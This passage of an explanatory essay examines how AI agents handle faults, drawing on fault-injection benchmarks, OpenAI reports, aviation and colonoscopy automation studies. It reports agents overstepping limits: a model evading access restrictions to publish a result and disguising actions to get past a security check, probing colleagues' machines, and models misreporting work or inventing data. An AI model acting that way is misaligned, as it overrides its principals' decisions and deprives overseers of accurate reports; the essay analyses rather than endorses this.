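Chen and colleagues then tried to improve recovery in two ways. They gave the model notes listing alternative tools, rules for retrying and checking, and estimates of the past recovery rate for each error. They also trained it on tasks with injected faults, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. At the 40% fault rate, the success rate on retail tasks held out of training was 20.1% with neither, 26.4% with the training alone, 36.9% with the notes alone and 40.8% with both.

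The notes helped most when the error was obvious, because an agent has to notice an error before it can follow instructions for handling it. They raised the success rate by 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled replies. The rate rose by only 2.7 points for outdated data and fell by 4.6 points for false data.

The evaluation covered only tasks that the agent could still complete. Chen and colleagues included impossible tasks in the training, but the original tests give no credit for stopping correctly. The improvement therefore shows more persistence and better switching, but not whether the model also learned when to give up.

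### When finishing the task hides the damage

An agent can reach the goal and still handle the fault badly. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models partly completed plans that already contained mistakes, such as a missing tool call or a wrong parameter. At each turn, the model had to write down what had succeeded and failed before revising the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually completed about 94% of the tasks. But it scored only about 55 out of 100 for the quality of its new plans, on a scale that rewards changing no more than necessary and finishing in few rounds. GPT-5.2 completed about 92% and scored about 41.

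The completion rates are far higher than ToolMaze's success rates with faults. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a model which must analyse the previous step every time is constantly prompted to look for errors. The clumsy repairs behind the low planning scores may be acceptable if the extra calls only look up the weather, but not if each one charges a customer's card.

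*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested that more dangerous case. The main fault it tested is a lost acknowledgement. An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, the service makes the charge, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell this apart from a charge that never went through. If it retries, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may report that the charge failed when it had succeeded.

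Sah and colleagues ran each task twice, once with the fault and once without it. They measured recovery only on tasks the agents had completed without the fault, so that a lack of basic skill would not count as a failure to recover. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. In the pairs where the fault-free run succeeded, the run with the fault also succeeded 46.7% of the time.

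Newer commercial models did no better. Under a fixed rule that retried any failed call up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of the runs it could otherwise complete, and the agent duplicated an action in 66% of all runs with the fault. GLM-5.2 recovered in 22%. These averages are uncertain because the test used only twelve different tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash's recovery rate runs from about 3% to 44%.

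Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. With the same two commercial models and the same retry rule, the recovery rate was 78% if the connection failed before the service had done anything and 21% if it failed afterwards. Retrying is harmless if the service has not yet done anything, but often harmful if it has. Describing such an agent as generally good or bad at recovery would therefore be misleading.

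The results also depend as much on the software around the model as on the model. A programmer can attach an identifier to each request so that the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. In the first tests, only three of the twelve tasks used services that supported such identifiers, and the two commercial models recovered in 33% of cases. When Sah and colleagues added support to all twelve, the same models recovered in 97% of cases, because the services now made the models' mistakes harmless. This is an example of robustness, since engineers foresaw the disturbance and designed for it.

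On four tasks where work could stop halfway, such as changing a database or deploying a new version of a service, neither plain retrying nor identifiers led to any recoveries. A rule that checked the current state before retrying recovered in 26% of cases, and all of these recoveries were in one task. There, the check showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could direct traffic to it. In another task, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the recovery method could not remove it. Leveson's requirements for human operators apply here too, because seeing a hazard helps only if the operator has an action available that will change it.

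These half-finished changes resemble the problems that engineers handle when they keep websites running, but a real outage is a harder test. In UndoBench, the agent knows its task and exactly one thing goes wrong. The engineer in the earlier example, who dealt with the faulty security update, first had to find out that something was wrong, and she also had to coordinate with colleagues.

### Where the error message appears

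Whether an agent recovers can depend on where an error message appears in its conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied this with 13 open models. An agent's conversation contains the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies, and an error normally appears as one of those replies. In the first experiment, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note next to the user's request. With this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to errors that a new call could fix.

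Removing the failed call from the record had a bad side effect on Llama models. When an error could not be fixed and the right response was to tell the user, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original record. After Woo and colleagues removed the failed call, it stopped in only 2%, even though the note explained that retrying would not help. When they kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

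Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the models and tried it on ToolMaze tasks. It raised success on open failures by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another test with longer tasks. One reason for the limited gains is that the software has to infer the kind of fault from the wording of the error. It gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's open failures and usually gave none for the rest.

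In another test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it. In some runs the service refused access, so the agent could not do the task honestly. With the ordinary error message, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. In the other runs it wrote a result file with invented data. With the rearranged message and a sentence of advice, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented no data.

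Each model was tested on only six tasks, so these percentages are rough. Still, inventing results is more worrying than reporting an error, because the user has no reason to look for the data elsewhere. Telling whoever takes over what happened, the last of the abilities listed earlier, can therefore matter more than overcoming the fault.

People are also sensitive to how a signal reaches them. The pilots of flight 32 cancelled the cabin crew's emergency call, but they were busy with a stream of alarms, whereas a small rearrangement of its record was enough to take Llama-3.3-70B from nearly always stopping to almost never stopping. An organisation that tests an agent in one piece of software can't assume the same model will recover as well in another.

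### Changing conditions and unfamiliar worlds

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents on surprises other than broken tools, using a grid game in which the player must collect three keys and leave through a door. The player sees only a small area around itself, and some of what it sees is wrong. The weather changes every 25 steps, which affects how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game moves the player elsewhere. After 100 steps, either the player's moves become less reliable or its sensors use more resources.

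GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, while Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. The paper emphasizes that the ranking of models changes with grid size. But each percentage comes from only 50 games, so the standard error is about seven percentage points, and much of the change in ranking could be chance.

A loss in the game is also not always a failure to adapt. By default, the map shows only two of the three keys the player needs, and the third has to come from a special tile or an unrevealed cell. There are two special tiles, and each produces a key at most half the time, so a perfect player who relied on them alone would find the third key in at most 75% of games.

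ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts agents into unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules by trial and error. The foundation reports that people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. In September, the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The score was 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own system for managing what the model keeps in its working record.

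This result is strong evidence that AI agents can cope with at least some new situations, since GPT-6 Astra evidently learned rules that nobody had explained to it. The 37-point gap between two harnesses on the same day also fits what Woo and colleagues found with much smaller models: performance depends heavily on how the surrounding software presents events to the model.

But learning an unfamiliar game differs from noticing that familiar work has gone wrong. A player in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that it doesn't know the rules and is expected to explore. In ToolMaze, the agent has a clear task and apparently reliable tools, and it must realise partway through that one of them is giving misleading results. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had the same difficulty, with no indication that their usual understanding of the aircraft no longer applied. Exploring a game also does no harm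 outside it, whereas an agent that experiments with a payment system may charge somebody twice.

None of the fault tests above includes GPT-6 Astra. The newest model in them is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's line of smaller, faster models. The strongest current models may well handle ToolMaze's faults much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, especially since many of the failures came from a lack of suspicion, which adding a paragraph of text partly corrected. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is some reason to expect this, but the models would still need to be tested on these faults.

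### What a list of faults can measure

A fault-injection test uses faults that its designers listed in advance, so it mainly tests robustness in Woods's sense. But the agent's developers may not have foreseen those faults, so an unwarned agent's first encounter with a hidden fault gives some evidence of how it handles surprise.

That advantage disappears once developers prepare for the faults on the list. Chen and colleagues tested their model on tasks held back from training, but with the same nine kinds of fault it was trained on. When they moved the model to other work without new notes, the gain shrank from 6.3 points in retail to 2.7 for airline customers and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. In a test about telephone service, any difference could have been due to chance. Some of what the model learned carried over, but most of the benefit was limited to work close to its training.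 None of these results shows how the model would handle a kind of fault outside those nine.

A tester could make the list of faults harder to learn by keeping whole categories secret and replacing them after each round. This would give a better estimate of how agents handle faults they haven't seen. But the tester would still have to think of the faults, so the test could only sample the unforeseen events an agent might face, as when an instructor invents a new emergency for a simulator session.

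The possible recoveries are also fixed. Zhu and colleagues worked out every valid route through each ToolMaze task in advance, and the simulated tools return prepared answers, so an agent can't find a solution that the designers missed. The crew of flight 32 used mobile phones, which nobody had put on the aircraft as backup equipment. An agent in a simulation has no such objects, so its score can't measure whether it would have thought to use them.

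These tests barely measure several abilities that crews needed. An agent in ToolMaze can abandon the whole task, but it can't give up a minor goal to protect a major one, as the engineer did when she switched off product recommendations to keep a website running. It has no colleagues to ask for help or to relieve when they are overloaded. The energy limit in the grid game comes closest to testing whether an agent keeps something in reserve.

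The fault tests also lack a matched group of people. ToolMaze's hidden failures are meant to be obvious to a human reader, but nobody has reported how many a busy person would catch under the same instructions to finish every step and trust the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fall from 77% to 6% shows that the model copes badly with hidden failures when it hasn't been warned about them. Researchers would have to give people the same tasks, tools and false data before concluding that replacing a person with the model would lose the ability to recover.

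## What do AI agents do when real work goes off plan?

The designers of a fault-injection test decide in advance which responses count as correct. In real work, an agent meets faults that nobody planted and that its instructions may not mention, so someone then has to judge whether it fixed the problem or created a new one. Most of the first-hand evidence below comes from OpenAI, which has published accounts of both useful repairs and serious overreach by its own agents.

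### Agents that fix broken experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which write and run software. By mid-August 2026, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Besides writing code, they increasingly gave technical help and monitored experiments.

An AI experiment based on a sound idea can still fail because of a fault in the computers or software that run it. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions where researchers could get help with such faults, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took over the traffic. Its staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting, though the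 company calls this evidence anecdotal.

The drop in questions suggests that agents deal with many everyday faults, because researchers whose experiments stayed broken would presumably go back to asking colleagues. The drop doesn't show how many faults the agents fail to fix. An agent may also get an experiment running again without removing the cause of the fault, and the researcher may not find out until it returns.

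OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The agents therefore completed fewer than half of these long tasks without an intervention, even if they succeeded at every one. If they succeeded at 70%, they completed fewer than 35% without one.

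We can learn less about recovery from this figure, because OpenAI grouped the tasks by length and not by whether something went wrong. Suppose people intervened in 55 of 100 successful tasks. The published figure would be the same whether the agents ran into a fault in all 100 and recovered without help in 45, or ran into a fault only in those 55 and never recovered without help.

Who started the intervention also matters. An agent that noticed it was stuck and asked a researcher for information showed one of the abilities that recovery requires, but if the researcher happened to see on the screen that the agent was going wrong, the researcher supplied that ability. Some interventions may have nothing to do with faults, as when a researcher changes her mind about what she wants. OpenAI's figure combines all of these.

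### Agents that ignore limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its restricted environment.

In one case, OpenAI tested the model on a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its work.

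In another case, the model had to solve a problem and discovered that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to obtain them, and when a security check blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It said openly, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the check.

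OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI added a monitoring system that reviewed the whole sequence of the model's actions and could pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

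To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Two of the misses look like clumsy attempts at recovery. In one, after a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring the user's other machines and tried without success to enter machines that belonged to other employees. In the other, after all its commands had stopped responding, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

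The second case resembles ordinary computer repair, since ending a stuck program is often the right fix. But the model's command was far broader than the fault required and could have destroyed other work in progress.

Similar problems later contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times used outside tools and services even if this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had done. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, although it was better at completing difficult tasks without help.

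### Recovery depends on purpose and authority

Whether an improvised action brings work back to an acceptable course depends on what the people it serves want from the work. Suppose the engineer who stopped the faulty security update had worked for a bank, and thieves were already exploiting the weakness that the update would fix. Stopping the update would have kept the website running but left customers' money exposed. The bank would probably not consider that a recovery, even though the engineer's action was the same.

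An agent can easily mistake a deliberate limit for a fault, because both may appear as a failed request. Finding another route is a recovery if a network connection has broken, but it defeats the purpose if somebody closed the connection deliberately. An agent in ToolMaze gets credit for replacing a removed tool because nobody in the simulation removed it for a reason, whereas somebody at a company may have had a good reason to remove it.

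Whether the model did well to publish the benchmark result depends on whose purposes count. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. The result was useful to those participants, but its release permanently took away OpenAI's choice of whether to publish it.

An action that serves the right purpose may still be somebody else's decision. On Qantas flight 32, the airline pilot travelling as a passenger saw the fuel leak on the tail camera picture and told the crew. He was qualified to fly but had no authority over that flight, so he left the crew to decide what to do.

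People often go beyond their formal role, and hospitals would work badly if they didn't, so a supporter of Safety-II could object that this standard is too strict. But the hospital secretary who kept her own checklist for patients on blood thinners went beyond her role only to look for mistakes, and she left the medical decisions to the physicians she phoned. The long-running model also took the initiative, but it overrode a decision that people had already made.

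The same standard applies to human improvisation. The captain of Lion Air flight 43 had the authority to fly on to Jakarta with the stall warning active, but it is doubtful that doing so served his passengers.

### The pilot's emergency authority

US aviation law explicitly permits pilots to improvise in an emergency. Section 91.3 of the Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. When an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send the FAA a written report of the deviation if it requests one.

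The rule does not try to list the emergencies or the permitted responses, so it also covers events that nobody foresaw. It relies instead on who decides, when they may do so, how far they may go and what they must do afterwards. The agents in OpenAI's accounts were in a very different position:

| | Pilot in command | The agents in OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law gives one identified person the final decision. | Users and the company set the limits, and the agents had no general permission to override them. |
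| Occasion | An emergency that requires immediate action. | An obstacle to finishing a task. |
| Knowledge | The pilot has a licence, training and a direct view of the situation. | The agents had text from their instructions and tools, and could forget instructions during a long run. |
| Accountability | The pilot may have to explain the deviation and can lose the licence. | The company could withdraw the model, but people had to answer for what it did. |

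Knowledge is probably the easiest of these to improve. A company can give an agent more information about why a restriction exists and train it to remember its instructions. Giving it authority is a decision for people. For example, a company could reasonably let an agent restart a failed server without asking, but not delete customer data.

Accountability is harder to transfer to an AI agent. A pilot who deviates from a rule shares the danger with the passengers. An agent has no licence or livelihood to lose, so the incentives that restrain a pilot don't work on it in the same way. Developers can discourage overreach through training and keep records of what the agent did, but a person or company still has to bear the responsibility.

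A small calculation shows why it makes sense to limit such authority to emergencies. Suppose an agent has found a way around an obstacle, and there is a probability *p* that the people it works for would approve. If they would not approve, the action does harm *h*. Asking them first prevents this harm but costs *d* in delay. Acting without asking is better only if

(1 − *p*) × *h* < *d*.

Suppose an action that would not have been approved does $2,000 of harm, and stopping to ask costs $20 in delay. If the chance of approval is 95%, the expected harm from acting alone is $100, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the agent should ask. It would need to be more than 99% certain of approval before acting alone. In an emergency where the delay would cost $50,000, the agent should act at once at the same 95% chance. The captain of US Airways flight 1549 faced such an emergency, as a delay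 of 35 seconds was enough to put the runway out of reach.

The model that published its benchmark result had time to ask its users first. It spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions, and leaving the result on Slack overnight would have done no harm.

The calculation assumes that somebody is available to answer and will answer correctly. If an agent asks about everything, people may start approving its requests without reading them, so asking prevents less harm. The calculation also assumes that the agent estimates *p* well. An agent that believes it is 99.5% certain when the true figure is 95% would put the expected harm at $10 and act without asking. A rule to ask when in doubt would not stop it, because it is already confident.

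### Wiener's literal-minded machines

This kind of overconfidence resembles a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1950. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) uses Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines to explain what may go wrong with AI agents. According to Woods, a literal-minded machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches its actual situation. Its actions fit the model, but they may do harm if the model is wrong.

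MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610, fits this description. Lowering the nose would have been right if the aircraft had been close to a stall, but the software could not detect that it wasn't.

Woods expects the danger to grow as people delegate more authority to more capable machines, because a capable machine does more damage when it is wrong. He calls such machines "strong and wrong", a phrase from his 2023 work with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. As evidence, he cites a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues re-examined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automated systems can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a problem and hide each other's faults. Crews played a central part in resolving these situations by changing which automated systems were active.

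That study is good evidence about aircraft automation, which mostly follows fixed rules. Woods extends it to AI agents by analogy, and the analogy fits some of their failures better than others. An agent that accepts false data from a tool and builds on it, as many did in ToolMaze, is literal-minded in his sense. The model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, however, identified the obstacle correctly and carried on, since its own comments described the security check as something to get around. More accurate information about its surroundings would not have been enough to stop it, because it also needed to treat the check as a reason to stop.

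### Can current models infer purposes and ask for help?

A natural reply to Wiener's warning is that current models are much less literal than the machines he had in mind. They can often work out what a person means from a vague request, and can ask when unsure. If they do both reliably, they can recognise when an instruction no longer serves its purpose, which MCAS could not do.

The first half of the reply has some support. OpenAI's agents increasingly succeed at tasks that involve several hours of research work, and they could hardly do so without filling in many details that the request left out. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful long tasks, and some of those interventions may have supplied details the agents had failed to infer.

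OpenAI expects its agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling the effects of their actions on the outside world. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, includes a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users give conflicting ones. In October 2026, OpenAI went further in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asking models to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying under human oversight.

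This describes an aim and is not evidence that models achieve it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also criticises the spec's examples. He thinks several considerations already settle the answers to many of them, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. If he is right, the examples are weakest where an agent most needs guidance, since its instructions and its users' likely wishes may well conflict in an unforeseen situation.

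The evidence that models ask for help at the right time is weaker. OpenAI's earlier models did stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, as a cautious agent should. But they were also less persistent, and in the benchmark case they failed to find a way past the restrictions before they gave up. They may therefore have stopped more because they lacked the ability to continue than because they understood why the restriction was there. If so, this apparent caution should disappear as models become more capable, unless developers train them to be cautious.

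Better training can probably reduce overreach. After OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember its instructions, the model stayed within them for longer, so some of the overreach seems to have come from forgetting. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope.

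An agent that can't tell faults from limits faces this trade-off. Training it to try harder makes it fix more faults but also break through more limits, and training it to stop sooner makes it do less of both. An agent that could tell them apart could fix more faults and respect more limits. Sometimes the agent can't tell which one it faces from what it can see, as when an administrator has closed a connection without giving a reason, and it can only find out by asking.

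OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that documents made with the model follow users' directions more closely. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's own safety report on the model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows human intentions, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

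Such an omission can undo much of the value of a recovery. A user who reads that a task is complete has no reason to check the step where the agent had trouble. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 was in a similar position after the incomplete report from flight 43.

### Which cases become public

The public evidence can't show whether useful repairs outnumber harmful improvisations, because companies and journalists choose which cases of each to publish. OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in publishing their successes. In the same September post, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge this. OpenAI's success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents fail more often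 on those tasks than on the others, the published rates are too high.

Selection also affects which failures get reported. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and journalists had good reason to report it. Journalists don't write about an agent that reads an error message, corrects a setting and finishes the job. Researchers may not mention it even to their colleagues, much as NASA's air traffic controllers never filed reports on routine trouble they had handled well. But a company can only disclose overreach it has noticed. OpenAI found its long-running model's misbehaviour because it was monitoring a limited group of users, and a company that monitors less closely will have fewer incidents to report even if its agents behave worse.

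Most of the missing information is about how often agents had the opportunity to overreach or make a repair. OpenAI's accounts describe individual incidents but don't include the number of sessions in which an agent met a limit and respected it. Ten cases of overreach would be alarming in a hundred sessions but much less so in ten million, and a count of repairs is just as hard to interpret without the number of opportunities.

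Outside assessors could fill some of these gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors could make the record of failures more reliable. To learn how often agents recover, they would also have to examine ordinary sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

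## What does an organisation lose or gain when agents replace people?

A company that hands work to agents also changes the jobs of the people who stay. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this change in industrial plants where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support, because designers leave them whatever could not be automated.

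After automation, the operator's job is mostly to watch the machine and take over, or call somebody, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that automation makes taking over harder. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something is probably wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

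Knowledge also fades without practice. Operators can invent a response to an unusual situation only if they understand the process, and Bainbridge says this understanding develops through use and feedback. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

How much practice the remaining staff get depends on how good the agents are. In a hypothetical office, ten people each handle 100 cases a month, and one case in a hundred is hard. Agents take over the easy cases and pass all ten hard ones to the one person who stays. She used to get one hard case a month, so she may become better at them than anyone was before. But if the agents improve until they pass on only one case a year, she gets almost no practice, and that case is likely to be very strange. Bainbridge makes the same point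 about industrial plants, where frequent alarms give operators experience, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

Training can't fully replace the lost practice, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies and letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

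Her paper draws on studies of plant operators and pilots, but much of it is reasoning. It does not estimate how fast skill fades. Barry Strauch, looking back on the paper, credits her with predicting problems that later led to accidents. More direct evidence on AI comes from medicine.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

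Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI assistance in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the percentages in the table can be compared only within each row.

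| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | AI period, AI on | AI period, AI off | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

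Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to AI help and recover once they stop using it, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't improve their results.

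The Polish result may also have other causes. When Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors and different patients could both have lowered the detection rate. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

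The second column of the table is another reason for caution, because even with the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. If the only change had been that doctors did worse when the AI was off, the rate with it on should have been at least as high as before. Either something else changed that winter, or the doctors became less careful on all days and the AI only partly made up for it.

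It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, averaging 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after, but the study was too small to show whether cancer detection changed.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill. Some studies suggest that clinicians keep or improve their skills. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors maintained their detection rates without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the results a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of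 computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that people who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak so far. But the doctors in these studies all still did colonoscopies themselves, with the AI pointing things out. An agent that replaces a person takes away the practice altogether, which is closer to what Bainbridge described. None of these studies tested that kind of replacement.

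Many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues also point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, part of this difference comes from that decline. In the Polish data, AI seems to add 2.9 points in the second period, but the rates with and without it are both below the original 28.4%. A company could similarly overestimate its agents if it tests them against staff who have already stopped practising.

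### Who is still paying attention?

People who do a task by hand also notice things around it. Bainbridge says that plant operators who control a process manually will notice odd behaviour in the readings they use, though they may miss it in others. When a computer takes over, nobody notices such behaviour unless the organisation gives somebody else the job of watching for it.

Giving somebody the job of watching doesn't work well either. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. She concluded that the monitoring must be done by alarms, which raises the question of who would notice a failed alarm.

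A person who has not been following the work also needs time to catch up. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. There is no time for this in an emergency. An AI agent could help by summarising what it has done, which no control panel could do in 1983, but only if it includes the obstacles it met.

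Automation can also free attention. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning more deeply with an autopilot when the aircraft itself had an emergency, since they no longer had to steer. When the problem was in the surrounding conditions, they reported planning less, presumably because the autopilot was handling it. In another experiment, the computer's help made results worse because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer's.

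The same difficulty arises when a person reviews an AI system's suggestions. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment with 199 people in which Buçinca and colleagues tested screens that made users think before accepting the AI's advice. Compared with screens that only explained the advice, these reduced how often users followed bad advice, but users liked them less. A company under pressure to work faster may well choose the screens that users prefer. The paper also describes an experiment in which wrong advice about chest X-rays made physicians less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so people can rely too much on a colleague too.

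### What happens to help between colleagues?

Much of the help in earlier examples came from people who had no formal duty to give it, such as the hospital secretary who phoned physicians about unusual treatment plans. A hospital that replaces her with an agent may copy her official tasks into the agent's instructions and never learn about the phone calls.

AI can also make help more widely available. Liu and colleagues summarise a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support workers, whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Workers with the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as those with more than six months' experience but no assistant. The assistant gave newcomers advice they might otherwise have had to get from a colleague or learn by making mistakes.

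The most skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. They may also have less reason to be there if everyone else can get advice from the software, but the team still needs them when the software has no good answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may look well coordinated but be fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist. In the invented office, the one remaining person is that specialist, and if she is ill, nobody can take the hard cases.

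OpenAI's experience could be an early sign of either development. Its researchers asked each other fewer technical questions as agents improved, which saved everyone time. But people who no longer ask for help stop learning which colleagues know what. Liu and colleagues propose measuring how often coworkers help one another, and how long it takes to bring a human expert into a difficult case. The support study measured productivity instead, so the claim that agents weaken informal help is plausible but largely untested.

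### How automation got in the crews' way

Organisations usually replace only some of their people, and those who remain have to cope with what the machines do. Rayo and colleagues re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents that show how hard this can be. One of their findings, which Woods lists in his slides on AI agents, is that one automated system can compensate for another's fault until the aircraft reaches an unusual state, from which the crew finds it even harder to recover.

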